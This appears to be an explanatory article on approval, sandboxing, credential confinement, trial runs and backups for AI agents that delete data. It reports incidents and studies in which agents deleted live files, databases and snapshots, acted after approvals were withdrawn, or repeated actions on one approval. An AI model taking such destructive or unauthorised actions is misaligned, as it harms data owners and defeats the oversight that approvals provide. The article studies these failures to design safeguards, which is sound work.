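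Supervision can help in some settings. As Hossain and colleagues summarise it, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who oversaw an agent were better at avoiding manipulative websites, though supervising narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

Asking for approval is also useful apart from catching mistakes, because whether a deletion is right often depends on what the owner wants, and the owner knows that best. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode's classifier came from misjudging consent. If the club's secretary approves the deletion of 412 named people, the software no longer has to guess whether the deletion is wanted.

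A person's approval counts as consent only to what they understood. A secretary who approves "clean up old members" has not agreed to lose 1,930 payment records that were not in the request. A poor request therefore weakens the case for approval as a form of consent, as well as the case for it as a way to catch mistakes. And when a company's employee approves the deletion of customer records, the customers have not consented.

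### What a deletion request should show

The table shows a request for the sports club, whose agent has planned the deletion and is waiting for the secretary to approve it. The last column shows which points researchers have tested and which are only reasonable inferences.

| Part of the request | What the secretary would read | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction | "Delete people who left before 2020" | Tested, but only together with a log of earlier steps |
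| Target | The `members` table in the live club database | Exact details tested, though not for deletions |
| Count | 412 of 1,100 members | Inference |
| Samples | Ten names, with the most doubtful first | Inference |
| Linked records | 1,930 payments, which would also disappear | Inference from the tests of showing consequences |
| Way back | A copy that the secretary can restore until 31 January, and nothing after that | Inference, though users say they want to know |

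The harness or the database should supply these facts, because the agent's own description may be wrong. The count should appear beside the total, since 412 people are more than a third of a club of 1,100 but nearly all of a club of 430. A secretary who expected to remove about 50 people can reject the request after seeing the count, without reading any names.

Samples help only if they are likely to include a mistake. Suppose 40 of the 412 people should stay, because an old import replaced their real leaving dates with 1 January 2000. Ten random names will include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If only four should stay, the chance falls to about 9%, and the secretary still has to recognise the name. Random samples are therefore better at exposing a faulty rule than a few odd cases. A program can improve the odds by putting doubtful records first, such as people who paid a fee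 last month or who share a leaving date with dozens of others. The full list should be available too.

People are least likely to work out for themselves which linked records a deletion will affect, since the command names only one table. One sentence may not be enough to describe a deletion that spreads through several tables. In the interface experiment, volunteers approved seven out of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps when they had the log, and the same number when they had the consequence summary. A list of the affected tables, with a count for each, is probably safer than a single total.

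*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, from interviews and a survey, that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. This shows that users want information about undoing an action, but not that they make better decisions when they have it.

### How often to ask

Anthropic's results suggest asking for approval rarely, while Yan found no benefit from fewer prompts. Both can be right, because nobody in Yan's study saw more than 18 prompts, so the study could not detect a decline that sets in after 50. Asking less often probably prevents some fatigue, but it won't help when people approve a request without thinking the first time they see it.

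Grouping deletions also gives the reviewer time to look properly. Volunteers typically spent 16 seconds on the simplest interface. At that rate, 412 separate prompts would take the secretary almost two hours. The secretary could spend ten minutes reading a single grouped request carefully and still save most of that time. But nobody can read 40,000 names, so a request of that size should be divided by the reason for deletion, with unusual records in a group of their own.

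Some checking can happen at times other than when the agent asks for approval. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) supervised their agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching the work and reviewing it afterwards. For changes that the owner can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel the action. The countdown is untested, but it would reserve approval requests for permanent changes.

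Software can also stop clear violations before anyone has to review them. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions directly, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, down from 52. They propose sending the uncertain cases to a person.

However, if software filters out nearly all the bad deletions, the reviewer will almost never see one and may stop looking. An organisation can check for this with the method used in the tester study. Every few months, the approval screen could include a current committee member in the list of people to delete, while the executor's own list leaves that person out. If the secretary approves the list anyway, the software can reveal the test and ask for a second look before anything is deleted. Nobody has yet shown that such tests keep reviewers of agents alert, but they would at least measure how often the club's secretary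 catches a wrong deletion in its own records.

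## Tying an approval to the exact change that runs

Suppose the club's secretary reads all 412 names and approves the deletion. The secretary has approved a description on a screen. Minutes or days later, a program that holds the database password runs a script, and the database accepts whatever the script sends. Unless someone has built a check between approval and execution, nothing ensures that the deletion matches the list.

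Bank payments have the same problem. Under European rules for remote payments, the code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and payee shown on the screen, and changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) draws two conditions for agents from similar security practice. A hijacked agent must not be able to produce the approval itself, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat that the agent can also write to fails the first condition, and an approval for "clean up old members" fails the second because it doesn't specify the exact action.

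### How the approved and the executed change come apart

The agent may edit the script after the secretary has read it. The edit can be innocent, such as when the first attempt produces an error and the agent fixes the script and runs it again. An approval for `python delete_members.py` still matches because the file name is the same.

The data can also change. If a volunteer fills in a missing leaving date on Thursday, a script that applies the rule "left before 2020" on Friday deletes someone who was not on the secretary's list.

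An agent can act twice on one approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again, receives a fresh permission and pays a second time. Repeating a deletion can also do harm. If the secretary has since restored a member who was on the list by mistake, the repeat deletes that member again.

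Finally, the run may have effects that nobody listed. A cascading delete can remove payments along with members, and a database trigger can write to a table that doesn't appear in the script.

Released products have had several of these faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories published by the makers of OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all for flaws that have been fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what ran, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For instance, a Cursor user who approved a command could also trigger arguments that the approval prompt had hidden. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed, as when OpenClaw ran a script whose contents differed from those the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and published advisories are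 a poor guide to how often such faults occur.

Developers who build their own agents can't assume that their toolkit closes the gap between approval and execution. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting tool calls by position, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval rules or the data before the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK does better on one point, because it ties the decision to a fingerprint of the call's arguments.

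If the software doesn't check that an approval is still valid, the model is unlikely to make up for it. Santos-Grueiro gave agents tasks in which someone withdrew the approval, or changed a fact it depended on, partway through. The instructions permitted the action only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agents received no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. When a tool result mentioned the change, the counts fell to one and zero. In some of the runs without notice, the agent had no way to find out, so the results are stronger evidence that the check belongs in the software that carries out the action than that the models judged poorly.

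### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for such a check. Only a small program, the adapter, holds the password for the database account that can delete data. The agent can ask the adapter to delete something, but it cannot use that account directly.

This arrangement is called credential confinement, and the rest of the design depends on it, because an agent with its own copy of the password can bypass the adapter. One way to set it up is to give the adapter a short-lived token that works for one planned action. Another is a network rule that forces every request through a program that checks for an approval. A third is a sandbox that hides the credential and leaves the agent a single command for requesting the action. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands that can access the user's own credentials,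 so installing an adapter next to them is not enough.

With the credential confined, a run goes as follows.

1. A manager program opens the run and fixes two things for its duration: the version of the approval rules, and the state of the ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter.
2. A validator examines the plan. Every route through the plan to the deletion must cross the approval step that the rules require.
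3. The reviewer sees the evidence that the rules call for, then approves, edits or rejects. The ledger stores the decision together with the reviewer's identity, the time, the version of the rules and a copy of the evidence.
4. The agent requests the deletion. The adapter makes four checks and runs the script only if all of them succeed. Otherwise it blocks the deletion, and the plan goes back for validation or the decision back for review.

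The entry stored in the third step is the approval record. An ordinary log line such as "the secretary approved" can't replace it, because the line doesn't identify the script, evidence or rules that a program needs to compare with the pending action.

### The four checks on one deletion script

Suppose the club's rules let the secretary approve deleting members who have no payment records, but the treasurer must approve any deletion that includes payments. The agent has written `delete_members.py`, which contains 412 record numbers.

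The adapter first compares the route the run has taken with the approval on file. If the run took the branch that deletes payments and only the secretary approved, the adapter refuses. The software that runs the plan records the route, or the validator reconstructs it from signed records of each step, so the check doesn't rely on the model's own report.

Next, the adapter checks that the reviewer decided under the version of the rules and the state of the ledger fixed at the start of the run. An approval from last spring, when any committee member could give one, fails if the current rules name the treasurer as the approver. But because the rules are fixed at the start, a run that began on Monday continues under the old version even if the committee tightens them on Wednesday. Santos-Grueiro is stricter and requires the approval, and every fact it depends on, to be current when the change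 is made. The stricter check suits most deletions better because they can wait a day. A club that uses the looser check can cancel all open runs whenever its rules change.

For the third check, the adapter computes a hash of the script it is about to run and compares it with the hash in the approval record, which is that of the script the secretary saw. A hash is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, and for a modern algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the secretary crosses out three names, the ledger stores the hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

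A hash covers only what is in the file. If the agent had written the rule `left_on < '2020-01-01'` into the script instead of the record numbers, the same script could delete different people's records next week without its hash changing. A script that loads its list from a second file has the same weakness unless the hash covers that file too. The approved material should therefore include the record numbers, the name of the target database and everything the script loads. The hash would still match after member 1187 rejoined yesterday, so the script also needs the plan's stopping condition for edited records.

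The last check applies when the adapter relies on an earlier decision. Suppose the first run stopped before deleting anything and the club wants to try again on Monday. The earlier decision can be reused only if the rules are the same version, all the relevant evidence matches exactly, and the reviewer still has the authority to make that decision. If the reviewer was a secretary who stepped down on Sunday, the decision can't be reused. If the conditions hold, the system writes a new record that points to the original decision. The adapter can use each record only once per run.

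That limit stops the simplest kind of reuse, but Xu and colleagues show that it's easy to apply it to the permission token instead of the person's decision. Many systems mark the token as spent, and an agent that is unsure whether its action worked then requests a new token for the same decision and gets it. In 10,152 simulated runs where the outcome was left unclear, agents frequently made equivalent calls again. Xu and colleagues propose counting uses of the decision in storage that survives a crash, and marking a use before the action starts. After a crash, the system resumes that same use with the same identifying key. This stops a service from applying the action twice, but only if the service recognises the key.

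### Tests of the guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design separately. They gave the validator 999 artificial plans. Some were sound, and others had a missing approval step, an approval of the wrong type, or an approval that covered only some routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. Because they wrote both the plans and the faults, this test checks whether the algorithm does what they intended, not how it would handle plans that real agents write.

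They also converted 271,035 public records of human decisions into the ledger's format. Most of the decisions were about machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and the rest were about code changes written by agents or suggestions made to writers. For all 252,386 records that included the reviewed item, replaying it gave the original hash. This confirms that the ledger can preserve what a reviewer decided on. None of the records contained proof of the reviewer's authority, so the researchers invented those details to test that part.

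Nobody has yet run the whole design in a working organisation or compared it with an ordinary approval system there. The experiments also didn't include attempts to break the adapter or steal the credential. Even so, the case for confinement is strong, for the same reason as the case for read-only accounts, while support for the more elaborate parts, such as fixing the state of the ledger, still rests mostly on design arguments.

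### Checking the result before it becomes permanent

All four checks happen before the deletion, so a script with the right hash can still set off a trigger that nobody knew about. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EffectMatch, a system that compares the approved outcome with what the run changed.

In the paper's example, an agent has approval to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Before the run, the application records the approved outcome, which is only this status change, and ties it to the current data and a single use. If someone blocks the supplier after the approval, the approval lapses. EffectMatch then runs the command in a database transaction that it holds open. The command reports success, but the database's own record of writes contains a second change because a trigger has added a notification. This differs from the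 approved outcome, so EffectMatch rolls back both changes and saves the rejection, which later steps must read before they start.

The agent may propose the approved outcome but must not set it, because then the check would only confirm that the agent did what it said it would. For the club, the secretary's approved request would define the outcome. If the request listed 412 members and no payments, EffectMatch would detect the 1,930 cascaded deletions in time to cancel them.

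The largest experiment used 206 simulated tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, with three runs of each. The researchers left some runs unchanged and omitted or repeated a write in others.

| Out of 618 runs of each kind | No check | Cancel if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean runs saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after an omitted write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
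| Wrong results saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The perfect column is weaker evidence than it looks because the approved outcome for these tasks was a saved copy of an earlier clean run. EffectMatch was given the right answer in advance and only had to compare results with it. A better test covered 12 tasks where the researchers worked out the approved outcome from the request and the starting data. EffectMatch saved all 36 clean runs and rejected all 117 wrong results. The table's middle column shows that tool errors were a poor sign of a wrong result, since many wrong results produced none and 21 correct runs had recovered from one.

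Running the comparison takes little time, typically adding about a millisecond in local tests of 18 tasks. A further check of the database's configuration added about 15 milliseconds in a separate test. Writing the approved outcome takes more effort, because someone has to specify in advance what each kind of task may change. The approved outcome also has to include more than row counts because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, two imports of 200 customers that differ in one name have the same row count.

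The guarantee has limits that matter for personal data. EffectMatch watches only registered tables, and it won't run if the database allows changes that EffectMatch can neither observe nor block. The guarantee also depends on administrators not changing the configuration during a run. EffectMatch locks the registered tables until the run ends, so a long run could keep the club's staff waiting. With an outside service that can't hold a change back, such as one that sends email, EffectMatch can detect an unapproved effect and stop later steps, but the email will already have been sent.

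### Approving a class of changes once

A standing approval, often a button marked "always allow", covers future actions that nobody has seen yet rather than one exact change. Santos-Grueiro argues that it can still be sound as long as software checks each new action against a recorded scope that covers the action's entire input. Kodathala and colleagues add that everything the person approved must stay fixed, except details the approval explicitly leaves open within a limit, and that the approval needs a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.

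A person could reasonably give a single approval for a rule that moves newsletters from five named senders to the trash if they are over 30 days old, at most 200 a week, until the end of March. Ordinary code can check every condition in the rule, and the owner can recover a message that it moves by mistake.

"Always allow" buttons usually grant much broader permission than an approval tied to one exact change. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines permanent approvals in Codex, which saves a rule based on the beginning of the command and applies it in other projects too. A rule that allows commands beginning with `python3` therefore allows scripts that don't exist yet, in folders the user wasn't thinking about. Where the rule is stored also matters, because the model must be unable to alter its own standing permissions. Joshi (2026) includes this requirement in *Anatomy of an Agent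 Harness*, which lists 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make.

Rules based on plain-language categories, such as "never delete anything", are easier for people to understand but harder for software to apply. Yan had a language model sort tools into such categories, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

The guarded-commit experiments suggest caution about approving broad classes of changes. One rule skipped human review for short, low-risk translations that had passed automatic checks of their terms and structure. In about 63% of the skipped cases, the original reviewer had changed the text, though many of those changes may have been matters of taste. A rule for code changes that touched only documentation did far better. When it was combined with exact reuse of earlier decisions, the outcome differed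 from the reviewer's in about 1% of skipped cases. Both classes sound safe when described in a sentence, which suggests testing a standing approval against past decisions before relying on it.

Permanent deletion is a poor candidate for a standing rule. The owner can restore messages that a faulty rule moved to the trash, but a faulty rule for permanent deletion destroys records until somebody notices, and those records can't be recovered. Whether a particular record should be deleted also tends to depend on things outside the rule, such as a dispute with that customer or a member's plan to rejoin. Most people seem wary of deciding in advance. In Yan's study, 29 of the 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for deletions.

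Some permanent deletions can reasonably go ahead without individual approval. For example, a company may have to erase job applications after six months, and it makes little sense to ask a manager about each one. The records to erase are exactly defined, simple code can select them by date, and the company can exempt any it needs for a legal claim. The company should approve that code, rather than an agent, to make the deletions. If an agent decides what goes in the trash and a timer empties it every 30 days, the agent's choices become permanent deletions that nobody has approved.

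### The smallest version that still works

No one is going to run a ledger, a plan validator and a transaction manager to delete 60 old contacts from a personal address book. Anyone with a tested backup that the agent can't touch needs none of these checks.

For deletions that can't be undone, most of the design's benefit comes from a hash, an expected row count and a credential the agent doesn't hold. For contacts in a small database, all three fit in one short program that the owner runs.

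1. The agent writes a plain list of 60 record numbers. It does not write the deletion command.
2. The program copies the list to a folder the agent can't write to, and shows the owner the names and the number of linked records in other tables. If the owner approves, it stores the hash of the copy, the expected counts, the name of the database and the time.
3. The program checks the hash of the copy and opens a database transaction. Inside it, the program marks the approval as used, deletes the listed records and counts what has gone from each table.
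4. If every count matches, the program commits. If one doesn't, it rolls everything back and cancels the approval, and the owner has to look again.

A list is safer than a script here because a script could contain its own `COMMIT`, which would make the deletion permanent before the program had counted anything. The "used" mark and the deletion go in the same transaction so that a crash can't leave one without the other.

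The credential needs the most care because an agent that runs under the owner's login can usually read any file the owner can. If the password is saved in a settings file, the agent could use it to make changes without approval. To prevent this, the owner can type the password each time in a window the agent can't read, or run the program under a separate account on the computer.

This version doesn't detect changes to a contact's details after the owner looked at the list, unless the list also records when each entry was last edited. It counts only the tables it was given, so it misses anything a trigger writes elsewhere. It also doesn't cover effects outside the database.

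An inbox can use an even simpler setup. The agent can move messages to the trash but can't delete them permanently, and the owner empties the trash by hand, using a login the agent doesn't have. The owner should end the agent's session before checking the trash, because otherwise the agent could add messages after the check and before the trash is emptied.

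## Sandboxes, copies and trial runs

An approval program protects records only from the changes that pass through it. An agent can still do damage beforehand, for example by emptying the wrong folder while it prepares the list of changes for the owner to approve. A sandbox reduces this risk by limiting what the agent can reach, and having the agent work on a copy limits the harm from a mistake. A trial run shows the effects of a change before anyone makes it permanent, and a backup lets the owner recover afterwards.

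| Safeguard | A case it stops | A case it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | A clean-up command that names the user's whole home folder by mistake | A `DELETE` sent to a database on another computer |
| Copy | A faulty merge rule that the agent tries on a duplicate address book | An agent that logs in to the live address book with the same password |
| Trial run | A rule that would delete 40,000 customers when the owner expects 412 | A farewell email that another program sends once the deletion is final |
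| Backup | A wrong deletion that somebody notices the next week | An address book that the agent has sent to a stranger |

People sometimes expect a sandbox, a copy or a trial run to give protection that one of the others provides. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, which is a copy, but nothing confined the agent to it.

### Codex's three sandbox modes

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for the commands that Codex runs on a user's computer. In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the default for local work, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace (the project folder and the computer's temporary folders). The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the limits on files and the network.

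The operating system enforces these limits, which also apply to any program that Codex starts. Even if `tidy_contacts.py` contains a hidden deletion, it can't delete files outside the workspace.

Willison (2025) quoted a command that Claude Code had used to delete most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder. A sandbox around the project would have allowed the first three deletions and blocked almost all of the fourth. It would not have helped if the user had started the agent in the home folder, because that folder would then have been the workspace.

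Codex turns network access off by default. One setting turns it on, and commands can then reach any address unless the user also lists permitted domains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Course slides from UT Austin give students a starting configuration with the network enabled and note that software installs fail without it. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and staff can't select full access.

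### Why a file sandbox doesn't protect a remote database

Suppose a cloud company hosts the sports club's database, and the club keeps the password in a settings file called `.env` in its project folder. An agent in `workspace-write` mode can read that file. It then starts a database program and sends `DELETE FROM members`. The limits on files don't prevent this, because the command deletes rows on the cloud company's server and changes no file in the project.

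If the network is off, the agent can't connect to the database and the records are safe. But an agent that has to work on this database needs the connection. A list of permitted domains only controls where requests go, so once the owner permits the connection, the sandbox lets through a `DELETE` as easily as a `SELECT`. The list still helps against stray requests. For example, PocketOS's agent could not have reached Railway's API from a sandbox that permitted only other addresses.

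The owner can also hide the password. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, a newer feature still in beta, which can deny commands any access to `.env` files even where the rest of the folder is open. These profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally follows the older settings and ignores the profile, so a long-time user could add the rule and get no protection from it.

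Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. OpenAI's staff configuration keeps Codex's own login and its logins for connected services in the operating system's password store. The password store doesn't protect a database password that a programmer has pasted into a project file.

### Database accounts with narrow permissions

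An agent that cannot read any password cannot log in to the database. Either a separate program has to make the changes, or the agent needs an account with too few permissions to do serious harm.

Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, offers an option for creating an account that can only read one database, and another for an account that can read and write one. The read-only account suits a planner. The read-write account is too broad for most clean-up work because it covers the whole database. For anything in between, the owner has to grant each permission in SQL:

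```sql
GRANT SELECT ON members TO tidy_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (deleted_at) ON members TO tidy_agent;
```

If `tidy_agent` has no other permissions, it can read the members table and mark rows as deleted. PostgreSQL will refuse a `DELETE`, a change to a phone number or a query on the payments table. The account could still mark all 1,100 members as deleted, though the club can undo this. To prevent it, the owner can use row-level security to limit the account's changes to certain rows, such as those with a leaving date before 2020.

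A read-only account may still be able to change data by calling a function. Whoever writes a PostgreSQL function can make it run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. If the club has a function of this kind that purges old members, a read-only account may be able to call it and delete them. An administrator who sets up a read-only account therefore has to check which functions it can call, as well as which tables it can read.

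### Database branches

Sometimes an agent can only find out whether a change works by making it, so it needs a copy of the data that it can write to. Branching creates such copies with little extra storage. In Lakebase, a service from the data-platform company Databricks, a new branch starts with all the tables and rows of its parent. The storage is copy-on-write, so the branch shares the parent's data and separately saves only what changes later.

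If the agent deletes 412 members on a branch, the parent still has them. Staff can connect a test version of the club's website to the branch, check for missing people and broken pages, and then discard the branch. They can also branch from an earlier point in the parent's history, for example to recover one wrongly deleted member from yesterday's data without undoing today's changes.

The data on the two branches is separate, but by default the accounts on a new branch have the same passwords as on the parent, according to Neon. An agent with the login for a branch can therefore also log in to the live database if it has the address, which it may find in a settings file. Marking the live branch as protected gives each branch created from it afterwards new passwords. Databricks' *Protected branches* gives the same rule for Lakebase. Branches created before the parent was protected probably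 still share the old passwords, because the new ones are set when a branch is created.

Changing a password after a leak doesn't fully fix this either. On Neon, a reset applies only to the branch where the owner runs it, and existing child branches keep the old password. An intruder locked out of the club's live database could still use the old password to open every older copy, each with a full set of members' records.

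### The privacy cost of a copy

A branch duplicates personal data, even if it takes up almost no extra disk space. Anyone with access to the test environment can read the members' addresses, and organisations often guard test environments less closely than live ones. A branch made in March also still contains the details of a member who had their data erased from the live database in April. Under the GDPR, the club is responsible for the copy as well as the original, which is a reason to give every branch an expiry date.

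A copy can also affect the people whose data it contains. If the test version of the website includes the program that sends payment reminders, that program may send reminders to the real addresses in the copied table.

Masking reduces these risks by replacing names, email addresses and other identifying details with invented ones before the agent gets the copy. It works well for testing whether a script runs, how long it takes and whether a cascade reaches the payments table, but poorly when the agent has to judge the details themselves. If masking turns "Ana Ruiz" and "Anna Ruiz" into two unrelated names, the agent can no longer tell that they may be the same woman. A masking program can give identical values identical replacements, which preserves exact duplicates but not near ones.

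Masked records may also still identify people. A date of birth and a postcode together can identify one member of a small club, and free-text notes often contain names that the masking program misses. The club could reduce the exposure further by copying only the columns the task requires.

### Running a change and then rolling it back

A trial run can work without a copy. The program makes the change inside a transaction on the live database, measures the effects and cancels the transaction. For the club's deletion, it would look like this:

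```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SELECT count(*) FROM payments;          -- 9,640
DELETE FROM members
  WHERE left_on < '2020-01-01';         -- DELETE 412
SELECT count(*) FROM payments;          -- 7,710
ROLLBACK;
```

The two payment counts differ by 1,930, the number of payments that the cascade would delete along with the members. The opening line excludes payments that other people enter during the trial, which would otherwise distort the difference.

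Hodnett's *Data and Script Operations* describes a product built around this method. Alchemist, a platform from the AI company Chipp, lets an agent propose SQL for a customer's live database. The system executes the statements and rolls them back, then shows the person an approval card with the exact SQL, the agent's reasons and the row counts measured in the trial run. If the person approves, the system applies the same statements. For most operations, the agent then runs a read-only check that the database has reached the expected state. Customers can let small changes that only add data skip approval.

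The card shows the counts at the time of the proposal, so the final run still has to check its own counts against them.

Scripts get weaker protection than SQL on the same platform. When a person approves a script for "dry run only", Alchemist runs it without the `--execute` flag. If the script checks for that flag, it reports what it would have done and changes nothing. Otherwise it makes real changes, so the reviewer has to read the code to know whether the dry run is safe. Running the script under a read-only database account would prevent changes to the database, but the first attempted write would cause an error.

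Prefect, which makes software for running scheduled data jobs, publishes an example job that clears old records from Prefect's own database. The job first shows what it would delete, without deleting anything, then pauses until a person approves or rejects the deletion in a form. Prefect suggests that users later hand this decision to an AI agent, once they have watched the agent's decisions in lower-risk environments. The agent investigates the system with read-only tools and returns a decision with a confidence score.

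That progression makes sense for logs of old software jobs, where the main question is whether the system is healthy. It works badly for customer records, because a high confidence score can't make up for facts missing from the database.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back restores the rows, but the trial can still affect other people while it runs. PostgreSQL locks each row that a transaction deletes or edits, and anyone else who tries to edit that row has to wait. Some changes to a table's structure lock the whole table, so others can't even read it. Nobody will notice a trial that takes 50 milliseconds, but one that stays open while the secretary reads 412 names could hold up the club's staff for ten minutes. The program should therefore roll back before it asks the secretary for approval. It can also set a time limit, after which PostgreSQL cancels the attempt.

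A rollback doesn't reset counters either. PostgreSQL usually numbers new rows from a sequence, and it never returns used numbers to that sequence. If an agent tries out an import of 500 contacts and rolls it back, the next real contact gets a number 500 higher than it otherwise would. The gap is harmless for contacts, but it can cause trouble with invoices if the law requires an unbroken series of numbers.

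Calls to outside services are the most serious limit. If deleting a member sets off a trigger that asks a mail service to send a goodbye message, the message goes out during the trial and the rollback can't recall it. If a separate program instead sends the message only after a deletion is committed, the trial never commits, so it doesn't show that the real run will send a message.

MySQL commits the open transaction automatically when it receives a command such as `DROP TABLE`, so a trial run of that command would permanently delete the table.

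A trial by rollback also needs an account with permission to make the change, which a read-only planner doesn't have. Chipp therefore has its system, rather than the agent, run the trial. The planner could also run the trial on a branch, where the locks and the lost numbers affect nobody, although triggers on a branch can still call real mail services.

Outside databases, changes often can't be rolled back. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the test itself caused the data loss. Anyone testing a deletion safeguard should assume it will fail, and run the test on worthless files under an account that can't open anything else.

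### Backups and reverse actions

A backup is the only one of the four safeguards that helps after a mistake has reached the live data, but it fails if the agent can destroy it too. DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses, lost two and a half years of records when an agent deleted both its database and the snapshots of it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026). In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the founder, Alexey Grigorev, says the agent ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes all the cloud equipment listed in a file. This followed a chain of decisions that each seemed reasonable, including running the agent with its permission prompts off. Grigorev recovered from the loss.

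An agent product's undo feature is not a substitute for a backup. Claude Code can undo edits made with its own file-editing tools, but not deletions, moves or copies made with shell commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

Some systems store a reverse action with each change instead of a copy of everything. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, an agent proposes documents for a searchable collection, and each save waits for a person's approval. The developer also writes a `revert` function that deletes the document the save added. Additions are easy to reverse this way, but to reverse a deletion, the function would need the record's full content, so the developer has to save it first. That creates a small backup of one record, and as with a full copy, someone has to decide where to keep it and for how long.

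### 25,000 documents from the wrong database

All four safeguards assume that the agent is working on the data its user had in mind. *Developer's AI Agent Deletes 25,000 Documents From the Wrong Database* describes an agent that was supposed to remove fake test records before a launch. The developer had a settings file with the correct login, clean-up scripts and a plan for which data to keep, but the agent allegedly connected to a different database and deleted 25,000 documents (database records) before the developer noticed.

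The article is thin evidence because it is second-hand and undated, and it doesn't name the developer, the database or the date of the deletion. According to the article, the mistake happened because the agent "apparently" worked out its database connection in an unexpected way. The article also suggests that the developer got the data back, though its opening describes the documents as gone.

The developer reportedly used "scoped credentials", meaning a login limited to what the task needed. This doesn't fit the article's account of a careful set-up that failed anyway, because a login that worked only on the test database could not have deleted anything elsewhere. Either the login covered more than the developer believed, or the agent used another one.

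Programs often take the database address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which may appear in several files and in the terminal session. If the terminal already has a value, many tools use it and ignore the one in the file. A developer who connected to the live database in the morning could open the settings file in the afternoon, see the test address and still run the script on live data. An agent that reads only the settings file before a deletion could make the same mistake. To prevent this, the script has to query the database it has connected to, confirm which one it is, and stop if it is the wrong one.

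### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

A case described in more detail appeared on Reddit in September 2026. A developer, whom the agent called Craig, had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he told it to copy the relevant files and work only on the copies. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to clear out an old test copy, called a mirror, and build a new one.

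The mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks normal but points to another folder, and these pointed back to the live files. The agent wrote a Python script to delete the mirror, with a guard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the guard didn't recognise junctions. The script followed them and, in 103 seconds, deleted 48,218 live files as well as the 7,332 it was meant to delete. The agent noticed afterwards and wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

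The project's earlier versions could not be restored from the local Git repository because the script had deleted the stored contents, leaving only an index of 7,221 file names. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a repository on the same computer is not an independent backup.

These facts come from the developer's own post, which has since disappeared from Reddit, so TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. The press reports repeat figures from that post, so having several of them adds little evidence. The technical explanation is still credible, because Python's usual test for a symbolic link doesn't detect junctions, and the language gained a separate test for them only in 2023. The figures also add up to the reported total of 55,550 files.

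Here the copy failed because it contained pointers to some of the original files instead of copies of them, much as a database branch can contain a working password for its parent database. A sandbox would have stopped the deletion if the live files were outside the folder the agent could write to and the sandbox applied that limit to each file's real location. A backup on another machine would have made it possible to restore the files.

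A trial run might have caught the mistake with almost no effort. If the script had first listed the files it was going to delete, using the same code that later deleted them, the list would have contained 55,550 files when Craig expected about 7,300. A different listing method could have stopped at the junctions and returned 7,332, which would have looked right. A trial run on a database should likewise use the exact statement that will make the change.

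### Prisma 8's marker

Some software now checks the target before changing it. One example is Prisma, a tool that programmers use to define and query databases. A migration is a change to the structure of the tables, such as a new column. According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), version 8 of Prisma stores a marker in every database that records the exact version of its current structure. Each migration specifies the version it starts from and the version it produces. If the marker doesn't match the starting version, the migration stops before it changes anything.

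Suppose the club's live database is at version 7 and its test database is at version 9. A migration from version 9 to 10 would run on the test database but not on the live one, even if the agent's settings pointed to the live database by mistake.

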